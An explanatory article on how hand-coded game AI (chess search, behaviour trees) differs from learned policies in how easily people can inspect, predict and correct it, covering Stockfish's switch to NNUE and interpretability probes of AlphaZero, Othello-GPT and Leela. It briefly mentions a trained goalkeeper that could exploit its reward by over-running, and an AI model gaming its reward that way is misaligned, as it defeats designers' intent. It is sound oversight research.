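# What oversight lost when learned policies replaced hand-coded game AI

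## How do hand-coded and learned game players choose what to do?

Game-playing programs include chess and Go engines, programs that play Atari console games, and the code for non-player characters, the guards, goalkeepers and soldiers that a video game controls itself. For decades people wrote all of these programs by hand. In a hand-coded player, programmers write the rules, search procedure and scoring, though they may let a computer tune some of the numbers. A learned player chooses what to do mainly with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training.

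Learned players are usually stronger, at least in games where someone has paid for enough training. They are also harder to oversee, meaning that designers have more trouble inspecting, predicting and correcting what they do. Someone who wrote a chess program can look for the line of code behind an odd move and change it. This is harder with a neural network because training sets its weights, and a single weight seldom represents anything a person would call a rule. Games give AI safety researchers a useful comparison because engineers have solved the same tasks by hand-coding and by training, and training also produces general-purpose AI systems such as language models.

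### Looking ahead and scoring

The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out the plan that most early chess programs followed. A perfect player would trace every line of play to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves a turn and 40 moves a game, Shannon counted some 10^120 such lines, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to make its first move. The program therefore has to stop early and estimate. The estimate comes from an evaluation function f, which gives a position P a number, high when White stands well. Shannon's example compares the two sides feature by feature and adds up the differences:

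f(P) = the sum, over all features, of weight × (White's count − Black's count)

Shannon's chess scoring formula gives queens a weight of 9, rooks 5, bishops and knights 3, pawns 1 and the king 200. It subtracts 0.5 from a side's score for each of its badly placed pawns, of which there are three kinds, and adds 0.1 for each of its legal moves. The king's weight exceeds everything else combined, so checkmate always dominates the score. Shannon admitted that 0.5 and 0.1 were rough guesses.

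Search uses these scores to choose a move. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Shannon drew such a tree, in which White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The individual scores below are invented but give the same three results.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worth to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +5 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

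Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each move is worth the lowest score in its row. White then picks the row with the highest worth. If Pᵢⱼ is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, the value of the starting position is

value(P) = maxᵢ minⱼ f(Pᵢⱼ)

This is the minimax value. Here it is +1, and White plays A. The predicted line of play, A followed by reply 2, is called the principal variation. A deeper search alternates between max and min for as many moves as time allows.

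Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program knows that A guarantees +1, it scores the first reply to B, gets −7, and drops B, because Black can hold White to −7 there whatever the other two replies are worth. It drops C after scoring the second reply. The program never scores three of the nine positions, none of which could have changed its choice. The savings grow quickly with depth. With 30 options a turn, two moves by each side lead to 810,000 final positions, but alpha-beta scores only 1,799 of them if the program tries the best moves first.

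The method is weakest where the search stops. If the last move it examines is White's queen taking Black's queen, the formula puts White nine points ahead, even though Black recaptures on the next move. Shannon proposed applying f only to quiet positions and following a series of captures until it ends. That helps with exchanges, but the program can detect a slower danger, one that lies a move or two past the last position examined, only if f measures some sign of it.

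### A guard as a behaviour tree

A video-game character has to act many times a second and is meant to make the game enjoyable rather than to win. Developers usually build these characters with finite state machines, behaviour trees, utility systems or planners, according to *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020).

A warehouse guard written as a finite state machine might have four states (patrol, investigate, chase, retreat) and a set of transitions, each triggered by an event. Seeing an intruder, for example, switches the guard from patrol to chase. Such a machine takes little compute to run and is easy to follow while it is small. But if every state can lead to every other, n states need n(n − 1) transitions, so the guard needs 12, and adding a fifth state raises that to 20. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, compare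 a transition to the old "goto" command, which makes a program jump to another line with no way back; whoever removes a state has to revise every transition that led to it. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the hand-coded goalkeeper in the football game *EA Sports FC 25* as a state machine with another state machine inside it, large, hard to extend, and prone to visible jerks when the state changes.

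Game programmers came up with behaviour trees in response. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) credits important early steps to Michael Mateas, Andrew Stern and Damian Isla, while noting that many of the ideas passed through blog posts and half-documented workshops. The guard's tree might look like this:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── health below 30?
│   └── retreat to the guardroom
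├── Sequence
│   ├── intruder in sight?
│   └── chase the intruder
├── Sequence
│   ├── noise in the last 10 seconds?
│   └── walk to the noise
└── patrol
```

The game runs the tree from the top at regular intervals, and each run is called a tick. Every node returns Success, Failure or Running. A sequence node goes through its children in order and stops at the first that returns Failure or Running. A fallback node, which some programmers call a selector, also goes in order but stops at the first child that returns Success or Running. On a quiet night the three checks return Failure, so the tick reaches "patrol" and the guard patrols. When an intruder appears, the next tick reaches "chase the intruder", which returns Running, so the fallback node stops there and the patrol ends. If the intruder wounds the guard and the guard's health drops to 25, the next tick stops at the first branch,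 and the guard retreats in the middle of its chase. The order of the branches produces this switch, so programmers don't have to write a transition from chasing to retreating.

Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) write in *BehaVerify* that behaviour trees have displaced hand-written state machines across robotics partly because they avoid all those transitions. Behaviour trees are also a standard tool in games. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) explains that Unreal Engine 5, a widely used toolkit for building games, has a controller that periodically checks a character's tree against the state of the game. *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025) repeats a common complaint that the developer still has to spell out the whole decision process in advance, but this requirement is what makes behaviour trees attractive for oversight.

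A utility system replaces the fixed order with scores. The designer might set the score for retreating at 1 − health/100 and the score for chasing at 1 − distance/20, and have the guard do whichever scores higher. With health 40 and an intruder 10 metres away, retreating scores 0.6 and chasing 0.5, so the guard retreats. At 6 metres, chasing scores 0.7, so the guard chases. Each formula is easy to read, but the guard's behaviour depends on how the scores compare. Developers told Jacob and colleagues that tuning became tedious and opaque with dozens of formulas.

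With a planner, the designer writes down actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes, and a search finds a sequence of them that reaches a goal. Given the goal "intruder caught", a locked gate and a key, the guard may fetch the key, open the gate and run through, although nobody wrote that sequence. Hand-coded players therefore differ in how much of their behavior is written out in advance. Even though people wrote every part of the planner's guard, they may still have to run it to find out what it does.

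### Policies that come out of training

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The guard's tree and a chess search are both policies. In a policy network, the rule is a neural network that takes in numbers describing the situation and outputs numbers describing the action.

Researchers at Electronic Arts trained a network to take over the same goalkeeper's positioning. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes in 110 numbers, including the relative position of the ball and the velocities of the nearest opponents. It outputs two numbers for where to move and one for how hard. The network in the team's 2026 paper has about 300,000 weights and runs in 170 microseconds, within a limit of 200. It is tiny by the standards of current AI but still far too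 large for anyone to read like a formula.

Its weights come from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. With a professional goalkeeper's help, the designers wrote a reward function that pays for saves, pays a little for keeping near the middle line, and subtracts something for fidgety movement. They needed the last two terms because the simulated keeper never tires, and could stop more shots simply by running about more than a human would. During training the keeper tries actions, and the algorithm estimates how much reward follows from taking action a in situation s:

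Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training then adjusts the policy's weights to make actions with a higher Q more likely. The designers chose what to reward but did not choose or write down the movements that earn it. Against an experienced human player, the trained keeper saved 54% of shots and the hand-coded one saved 48%.

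In two-sided games, a program can also learn through self-play, which means training against copies of itself. Its opponent improves as fast as it does, and each finished game shows which positions led to a win. Those results can train a value network, which estimates from a position how the game will end. Like Shannon's f, the network evaluates positions, but it does so without terms that anyone has named.

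Networks of both kinds can also guide a search. Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one simulation at a time and spends most of them on promising moves. Early versions judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, which explains the name. In the version behind AlphaZero, a program from the Google company DeepMind, each simulation starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest

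average + c × prior × √N / (1 + n)

Here "average" is the mean result so far of the simulations that have tried the move, "prior" is the probability the policy network gives the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the value network scores it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. Suppose c is 1 and only two moves have been tried. The first has an average of 0.52 after 40 simulations and a prior of 0.3, and the second has an average of 0.50 after 5 simulations and a prior of 0.2. Their scores are about 0.57 and 0.72, so the next simulation tries the second move. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

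People wrote that formula and the loop around it. AlphaZero combines learned judgement of positions with hand-written search, and many other strong players also mix learned and hand-written parts. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game *Dota 2* in 2019, chose its actions directly from a network, without search. Hand-written scripts bought its items and ran its courier, though, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). The same review describes how a system by the Chinese company Tencent picks its team of heroes in *Honor of Kings*, a similar mobile game. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, with a value network to predict which line-ups will win.

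### The changeover, and where it has not happened

Game programs used learning almost from the start. *Computer Chess and Search* dates the first report of a full working chess program to 1958. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM published his work on a checkers program that adjusted the weights in its own evaluation function, partly by playing against a copy of itself. But Samuel had written the function's terms, so each weight belonged to a named feature. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was still a hand-coded player. Its chips examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them by features that people had designed.

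Game players broke with hand-coding when networks began to learn the features as well. In 2015 DeepMind published a network that had learned dozens of Atari games from pixels. Its AlphaGo, trained first on human games and then by self-play, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in March 2016. In 2017 AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, without human games, and beat Stockfish, then the leading hand-coded chess engine. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers announced that they had added a small neural network to score positions inside its existing alpha-beta search, which raised its Elo rating by more than 80 points.

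Commercial video games have shifted much less to learned policies. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, state machines and behaviour trees still run most commercial game AI, as they did in 2014, because studios put predictability and designer control first. A behaviour tree and a planner together control the soldiers in *Battlefield 6*. Sestini and colleagues, who work on learned characters, argue that learning should complement hand-coded systems rather than replace them.

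A learned character does not always play better than a hand-coded one. In *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games*, Liu, Cann and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker AMD built a character for a small shooting game in three ways. Against an aggressive hand-coded opponent, a pure behaviour tree won 59% of the time, the same tree with trained networks for its skills won 53%, and a single trained network won 41%. More training might well have reversed the order, but a studio has to pay for it, and pay again whenever the game changes.

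Some commercial games are exceptions. EA adopted its goalkeeper method in what was then the latest release of the series, and Sestini and colleagues list *Gran Turismo*, *Naruto Mobile* and *Arena Breakout* as other commercial games with trained characters. Language models are also starting to appear in games. AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) announces a talk on PUBG Ally, a teammate from the studio Krafton that talks with players and is already in live use. AI and Games Conference's *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026) outlines a system for *Starship Troopers: Extermination* in which a language model turns a player's spoken order into a plan for the squad, while the game's existing code still handles movement. Slow responses are one obstacle to wider use. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a survey of research systems, found response times between 2.6 and 15 seconds,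 and it names quality assurance and cost among the other barriers.

Much of this evidence comes from people who develop learned characters and would have reason to report rapid adoption if they saw it, so their account is more believable. However, it rests on professional judgement rather than a count of shipped games.

### Inspecting, predicting and correcting

Designers could lose the ability to inspect the guard, meaning to find out why it does what it does. If a tester sees the guard break off a chase and walk away, the designer can look up which nodes ran on that tick and find that "health below 30?" returned Success, which fully explains the behavior. If a policy network controlled the guard, the same log would contain the input numbers, the output numbers, and hundreds of thousands of multiplications in between.

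Predicting means working out what the system will do in situations nobody has tried. A designer can tell from the tree that a healthy guard who sees an intruder will chase the intruder and ignore any noise elsewhere, because the noise branch comes later. A wounded guard normally retreats, but if the guardroom door is locked, "retreat to the guardroom" returns Failure, the fallback node moves on to the next branch, and the guard chases the intruder. This exception is easy to miss, but a careful reader can find it in the hand-written code without running the game.

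Correcting a guard means changing one behaviour without changing the others. To stop the suicidal chase, the designer adds the check "health at least 30?" to the front of the chase sequence. Healthy guards behave as before. The designer can also easily see from the tree that a wounded guard with a locked door behind it will now go back on patrol in full view of the intruder, so it probably needs a branch for hiding. To correct a learned guard, the designer would have to adjust the reward or the training situations, train it again, and then test whether any other behaviour had changed.

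## What can be read in a chess engine before and after its evaluation is learned?

Until August 2020, the chess engine Stockfish scored positions with a formula that people had written, which its developers call the classical evaluation. It then held both the formula and a small neural network of a type called NNUE until July 2023, when the developers deleted the formula. The alpha-beta search stayed hand-written throughout, so Stockfish shows fairly clearly what a reader of the code loses when only the scoring changes from hand-written to learned.

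### The classical evaluation

The classical evaluation follows Shannon's plan of adding up weighted differences between the two sides, but uses many more features. The `eval` command printed the result term by term. In June 2021, when Stockfish still had both kinds of scoring, the developer Tomasz Sobczyk extended this printout and attached an example. The example survives in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), from a site that tests new versions of the engine. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight. White has five pawns and Black has six, with Black to move. The numbers below are in pawns, and positive numbers favour White. The fourth row combines four rows of the original.

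| Term | What it measures | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Value of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stand on | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as having both bishops | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawns | Doubled, isolated and connected pawns | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens | Good and bad posts, such as a rook on an open file | +0.06 | −0.26 |
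| Mobility | Useful squares that each piece attacks | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| King safety | Pawn shelter and enemy attacks near the king | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | Attacks on weak or valuable pieces | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed pawns | Pawns with no enemy pawn able to stop them | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Space | Safe squares behind a side's own central pawns | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Winnable | How easily the side ahead could convert its lead | 0.00 | −0.03 |
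| Total | | −1.03 | −2.14 |

A chess player can see from these rows that Black has an extra pawn and a passed pawn, White's pieces move more freely, and Black stands better overall. A player who disagrees can point to the row they think is wrong.

Each row also breaks down into smaller parts. From April 2017, anyone could enter a position in the interactive Stockfish Evaluation Guide and browse the tree of subterms, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for chess engine developers. The tree ends in plain numbers. In a copy of the late classical code, *nlproject / src /evaluate.cpp*, a knight with no useful squares lowers its side's score by 62 units in the middlegame and 79 in the endgame, where a pawn is worth 208. With two useful squares, the penalties fall to 12 and 31.

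The table has two columns because features change in importance as pieces leave the board. An exposed king, for example, matters more while there are queens to attack it. The program measures how far the game has gone with a number p, which runs from 128 (middlegame) down to 0 (endgame). The companion file *nlproject / src /material.cpp* computes it as

p = 128 × (N − 3,915) / (15,258 − 3,915)

N is the combined value of all the pieces except pawns and kings, and the program never lets it go outside the two limits in the formula. If M and E are the middlegame and endgame totals, the score is

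score = [p × M + (128 − p) × E × s/64] / 128

The scale factor s is normally 64, which leaves E unchanged. In the example, N is 15,042, so p rounds down to 125, and the score is (125 × −1.03 + 3 × −2.14) / 128, or about −1.06. The program then rounds to a coarser step and prints −1.00. If the players traded most of their pieces and the rows stayed the same, the score would move towards −2.14.

The scale factor handles endings in which a lead is worth less than it appears. The forum thread *Stockfish eval output* shows one where White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a bare king. The endgame column gives White 5.01 for material. But the game is a draw, because Black's king sits in the corner where the pawn would promote, and the bishop can never drive it out since it moves on squares of the other colour. A special rule recognises such endings and sets s to zero.

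### How readable was it?

The old `eval` printout omitted the game phase and the scale factor, which were needed to get from the two totals to the final score. When a user in another thread, *SF6 eval command output*, wanted to work out that score, others suggested that he modify the program or do the arithmetic himself.

The rows of the table are also less separate than they look. King safety starts from a danger count, in which each knight attacking the area around the king has a weight of 76, each bishop 46, each rook 45 and each queen 14. The program multiplies the sum of these weights by the number of attackers, so a lone knight contributes 76, while a knight and a bishop together contribute 2 × (76 + 46) = 244. The program adds other items, including the difference in mobility, which already has its own row. Then it squares the total and divides by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty.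 A danger count of 1,000 gives a penalty of 244 units, a little over a pawn, and a count of 2,000 gives 977, more than four and a half pawns. The same bishop move might therefore change the score slightly in one position and drastically in another. The Chessprogramming wiki warns that hidden dependencies of this kind can make an evaluation function hard to maintain.

Queens are the most dangerous attackers in chess, despite their low weight in the list. The code accounts for this elsewhere by cutting the danger count heavily when the attacking side has no queen, so reading the list as a ranking of attackers would be misleading. The Stockfish team's notes on version 12 describe the classical terms as "handcrafted by experts, tested and tuned" in automated matches, so a knight counts 76 because versions with numbers like it won more games, not because anyone derived the number from chess theory.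 In the thread *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, a user asked what the limits 3,915 and 15,258 were based on, and why nobody had changed them when the piece values changed. Eelco de Groot explained what the limits do and recommended looking in the code, which would show how the program uses them but not why someone had chosen them.

Deep Blue had a much larger hand-written evaluation. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that its chips recognised roughly 8,000 patterns, each with its own value, and that they set most of the values by hand. A separate program filled in these values at the start of every search, so a pattern could be worth more on one move than on the next. Probably no one could have predicted Deep Blue's score for a complicated position by reading the design.

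Still, a patient reader could work out how the classical evaluation reached its score. Every number in it belonged to a named term, and the rows added up to the total. If Stockfish overrated an attack, a developer could trace the error to a row, then to a subterm, then to a line of code. The reader might not learn why the weight was 76, but would know that it applied to knights near a king.

### The network that replaced it

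NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials reversed. Shogi (Japanese chess) programmers used it first. In the version that Stockfish adopted in 2020, each input is a yes-or-no fact about one king and one other piece, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on e5". There are 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece, and 10 kinds of non-king piece, which makes 40,960 possible facts. With 25 pieces on the board, as in the example, only 23 of them are true for each king.

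Every fact f has a list of 256 weights, w(f). The network adds up the lists for the facts that are true, together with a fixed list b:

a = b + w(f₁) + w(f₂) + … + w(f₂₃)

It does this once for each king and joins the results into 512 numbers. As Ronald de Man explains in *Stockfish NNUE*, it then clips each number to between 0 and 127 and multiplies all 512 by a grid of weights to get 32 new numbers. Another layer turns those into 32 more, and the last layer produces a single score. When a knight moves, most of the facts stay the same, so the program subtracts the knight's old list and adds its new one instead of starting again. That makes the network fast enough to run inside a search that scores tens of millions of positions a second. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), the input layer has 10.5 million adjustable numbers and the remaining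 layers have 17,500.

The learned evaluation's inputs are as easy to understand as anything in the classical code, and its output is a score like the old one. Between them are hundreds of numbers that nobody named, though researchers have found traces of human chess concepts in other chess networks. Anyone can download the weights and check the arithmetic, but a developer who traced a bad score to the 140th of the 512 numbers would not know what that number stood for or what else would change if it were different.

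The weights came from fitting the network to scores rather than from anyone's opinion about chess. Stockfish's developers trained the first network to reproduce the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions. Current training uses hundreds of billions of positions. According to the Stockfish team's notes on version 19, another network, from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, which is modelled on AlphaZero, scored them all.

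The networks have grown as well. Since Stockfish 14, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, eight small networks have shared one input layer, and the number of pieces on the board determines which of them gives the score. A recent source file, Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, has 3,072 numbers where the first version had 256. According to the Stockfish team, version 18, released in January 2026, added inputs for which pieces are under threat. Version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. These inputs resemble the old rows for threats and pawns, but training determines how much a threat matters and how it combines with everything else, and the printout has no row that shows the result.

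### What the printout offers now

Stockfish still has an `eval` command, but it no longer prints the table of named terms. According to *UCI & Commands*, the engine's current documentation, the command prints an estimated value for every piece, a table with a line for each of the eight small networks, and the final score. The documentation calls this "a very rough evaluation" and advises against using it for most purposes.

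The June 2021 printout has both kinds of information for the same position. The classical score is −1.00, which favours Black, while the network's is +1.54, which favours White. A user would have to search the position to decide between them.

The classical table at least shows what Black's advantage consists of. The network's evaluation has only two parts, "material" and "positional". The material part favours Black by 0.57, which fits the extra pawn, and the positional part favours White by 2.12. The printout doesn't divide the 2.12 any further, although it outweighs the material part and is what a user would want explained. Hand-written code then adjusts the network's output before the search uses it, and the printout ends with the adjusted figure, +2.38.

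To get a piece's value, the program takes the piece off the board, has the network score the position again, puts the piece back, and prints the difference between the two scores. In the example, White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns and Black's only 5.04. This suggests that White's queen, which is deep in Black's territory, accounts for much of White's advantage in the network's evaluation.

These values are easy to overinterpret. The classical rows add up to the classical score, but the 23 piece values add up to about +16.2, more than ten times the network's score. Removing a piece also changes what the other pieces can do, and the method cannot divide those effects among the pieces.

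Some of the numbers come from positions that the engine would never score in a game. Black's pawn on h4 has a value of +1.17, as if it were helping White. It stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1, so removing it leaves White's king in check on Black's turn, which cannot happen in a legal game. Black's bishop on e8 has a strangely low value of 1.62. Without it, White's queen would be giving check, and Stockfish's search does not use the evaluation when a king is in check. The printout doesn't mark either case, so users need to know both chess and the method to discount these values.

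The meaning of the final score has also changed. A score of +1.0 used to mean an advantage of about one pawn. The network's scores are much less tied to material, so the Stockfish team rescaled them, and +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning. The new score is arguably easier to interpret, but it forecasts the result and no longer counts anything on the board.

### Removing the old code, and what it cost

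Stockfish's developers kept the classical evaluation unchanged for three years, hoping it might supply ideas for the network or the search. It never did, according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the message attached to the change that removed it. By then the old code was about 25% of the program, and Stockfish used it only for positions that a large material lead had nearly decided, where its speed made up for its inaccuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the version without it lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points. In the first test, that version won 24,916 games, lost 25,592 and drew the rest. In the message, the developers call the classical evaluation "probably the best of its class" and conclude that maintaining it was no longer worth the effort.

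The evidence suggests that Stockfish removed its classical evaluation in July 2023, though sources differ on the date. Soszynski (2023), in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess, dated the change to 11 July, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a cleanup commit from 13 July. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the removal to version 16, but that version was released on 30 June and so still had the old code. Stockfish's own documentation has given August. The first release without the old code was 16.1, in February 2024, as the Stockfish team's notes confirm.

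Those losses of about two points understate how much strength a readable evaluation gives up, because the network was already scoring nearly every position in both versions. The developers estimated that the classical evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to score about 19%. The first tests, in August 2020, had put the gap at around 90 points, so it widened as the networks improved.

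Readability itself probably accounts for less than the full 250-point gap, because the developers improved the network's evaluation and froze the classical one. Ben Krik, in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, estimated that version 16 with its network switched off was still among the top 14 or 15 engines. Any of those would beat the world champion, so the lost strength matters a great deal in a contest between engines but very little to a person who only wants an opponent or a teacher.

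The developer of ShashChess, a modified version of Stockfish, wanted it for those purposes. Posting in the same discussion as amchess (2023), he called the removal a very bad idea. He argued that the classical evaluation had about a dozen main factors, which matched those in chess strategy books. He could turn them on or off to make the program play like a human of a given strength, whereas Stockfish's own handicap mode plays at full strength and adds random errors. Students could also compare the two evaluations to see where human understanding of a position fell short. He described NNUE as a "blackbox" with unknown factors and weights. The weights are in fact public, but the network has no separate "king safety" term that someone could turn off.

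syzygy (2023), another regular on the forum, replied that the classical evaluation was a lot of code to look after, and that standard Stockfish had never let users adjust its terms. Anyone who wanted to do so already needed a modified version, and a modified version could keep the old code. Stockfish's purpose was to be strong, and other engines could serve other needs. ShashChess did keep the classical evaluation, for its handicap mode only. The two ended on good terms, with syzygy calling the removal a judgement call by the maintainers.

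Both were partly right. Nobody lost access to the old code, which is free to copy. But the strongest engine no longer came with an explanation of its scores in human terms, and a copy of the old code will be less and less useful for explaining why the current engine chooses a move.

### What the search still shows

The search prints the same kinds of information whether the evaluation is hand-coded or learned. For each depth it reports a score, the number of positions examined and the principal variation. In one example in the documentation, starting from the opening position, Stockfish's principal variation begins with a knight move at depth 9, after 8,541 positions. At depth 10, after 20,978, it begins with a king's pawn move instead. By depth 12 it is 1. e4 e6 2. d4 d5 3. Nc3 dxe4 4. Nxe4, with a score of +0.38.

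Users can also examine moves the engine did not choose. One setting makes it print its several best lines instead of one, and another restricts the search to moves the user names. A player who wonders why Stockfish avoided a capture can make it search that capture and read the reply that refutes it.

Engines with Monte Carlo tree search, such as Leela Chess Zero, can instead list each move's simulation count, average result and prior, which is the probability the network gave the move before the search. A user can then see whether the network favoured a move from the start or the move rose during the search. But the counts measure only how the search divided its simulations among moves, and don't explain why the network rated a move or position as it did.

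After the evaluation is learned, an investigator can also still reproduce an odd move and examine the search that led to it. A given version of Stockfish, run on one processor thread to a fixed depth, examines exactly the same positions every time. Stockfish 15 visits 8,129,754 positions in its standard benchmark, and developers use such totals to confirm that they are all testing the same code. A network doesn't change this, because its arithmetic gives the same answer each time. Searches on several threads can differ from run to run, but this was also true with the classical evaluation.

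How much a user can learn from the record depends on where the line ends. After 1. g4 e5 2. f3, Stockfish reports that Black's queen gives checkmate on h4, and the user doesn't need to examine the evaluation. A line that wins a rook is nearly as clear. But the example from the opening ends in an ordinary position with all the pieces still on the board, and the score of +0.38 depends on how the engine evaluates such positions. With the classical evaluation, a user could play out the line, run `eval` on the final position and see whether the advantage came from mobility, space or something else.

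Even then the match was only approximate, because the search may look at captures beyond the end of the printed line. It is now less exact, because Stockfish 18 adjusts its evaluations using patterns from earlier in the same search, so a position's score can depend on which positions were searched before it. With a network, a user who plays out the same seven moves sees an estimated value for each piece and a single positional score that isn't broken down further.

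## What have researchers found inside learned game players?

Researchers have tried to break down the output of networks other than Stockfish's, mainly ones that play chess, Othello and the puzzle game Sokoban. The most thorough attempt on a strong chess network is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which Lin, Jin and colleagues split all of the network's layers into smaller parts and followed a missed checkmate through them.

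Work of this kind grew out of two simpler methods. In probing, researchers try to read a concept, such as mobility, from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a particular position. In activation patching, they copy some of those numbers from one run of the network into another and see whether it chooses a different move.

### Reading a concept with a probe

To build a probe, a researcher picks a concept that a program can already calculate, runs the network on many positions, and records the activations z₁, z₂, … at one layer. The researcher then fits a weight for each activation, and a constant b, so that

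g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

comes as close as possible to the concept's value c. This is a linear probe. The last step is to test it on positions that played no part in the fitting. The network itself stays the same throughout.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted probes at all 20 layers of AlphaZero's network, each of which has 16,384 activations. For concepts they took the terms of the classical evaluation in Stockfish 8, an earlier version of the engine, and added 116 features of their own, such as forks and pins. For each numerical concept they used 100,000 positions from human games for fitting and 30,000 for testing, and chose the weights that minimised

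average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

The second part pushes most of the weights to zero. The probe then has to make do with a few activations and cannot easily assemble the concept by itself. The researchers scored each probe by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between c and its average)

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average. If three positions have mobility scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the probe predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, r² is 1 − 0.02/0.18, or about 0.89.

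Although AlphaZero was trained without human games, a probe could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers of the network. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with greater accuracy at later layers. Some concepts about pawns were hard to predict at any layer. The penalty on the probe's weights may partly explain this, since there are more pawns than any other type of piece and the probe may need more activations to cover them.

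In all 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because its search plays out captures before scoring a position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture.

McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from the difference between the two sides' counts of each type of piece. The fitted weights settled near the usual textbook values, much like those in Shannon's formula.

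None of this shows that AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose moves. A probe for mate threats might have detected enemy queens near the king, which often accompany such threats, and later layers may not use the information that a probe detects. McGrath and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations by fitting probes to the raw input and to random numbers, but they acknowledge that probing measures only correlation. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, therefore combined probes with tests of the program's behavior.

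### Othello and the choice of labels

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and flip their opponent's discs. The models learned from lists of moves and never received the board. The results support an earlier finding that such models still keep track of which discs are where. Researchers nearly missed part of that finding because they had labelled the discs in an unhelpful way.

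The original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move from a list of earlier moves. The researchers then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. Probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy of the model, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. Because a neural-network probe can do some of the computation itself, these results left some doubt about what the model had stored.

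A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) got a linear probe to work even on a model with a single layer. The information had already been there in a simple form, but the first linear probes were trained to classify discs as black or white.

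Othello researchers also tested for causation by changing the activations in the direction the probe had found, so that a disc registered as belonging to the other player. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) sums up this line of work by saying that the model first updates its record of the board and then computes the legal moves from it.

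### Look-ahead in Leela

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that a chess network can work out a checkmate and then choose a different move. They were following up on *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, in which Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead by itself, without a search running on top of it. The network has 109 million weights in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

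One of their puzzles can serve to explain activation patching. White wins by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and then giving checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the network on this position and note the probability p that it gives the knight move.
2. They run it on a "corrupted" position, which differs by a single piece, and save the activations. They pick a difference that changes Leela's choice a great deal but hardly affects a weaker network.
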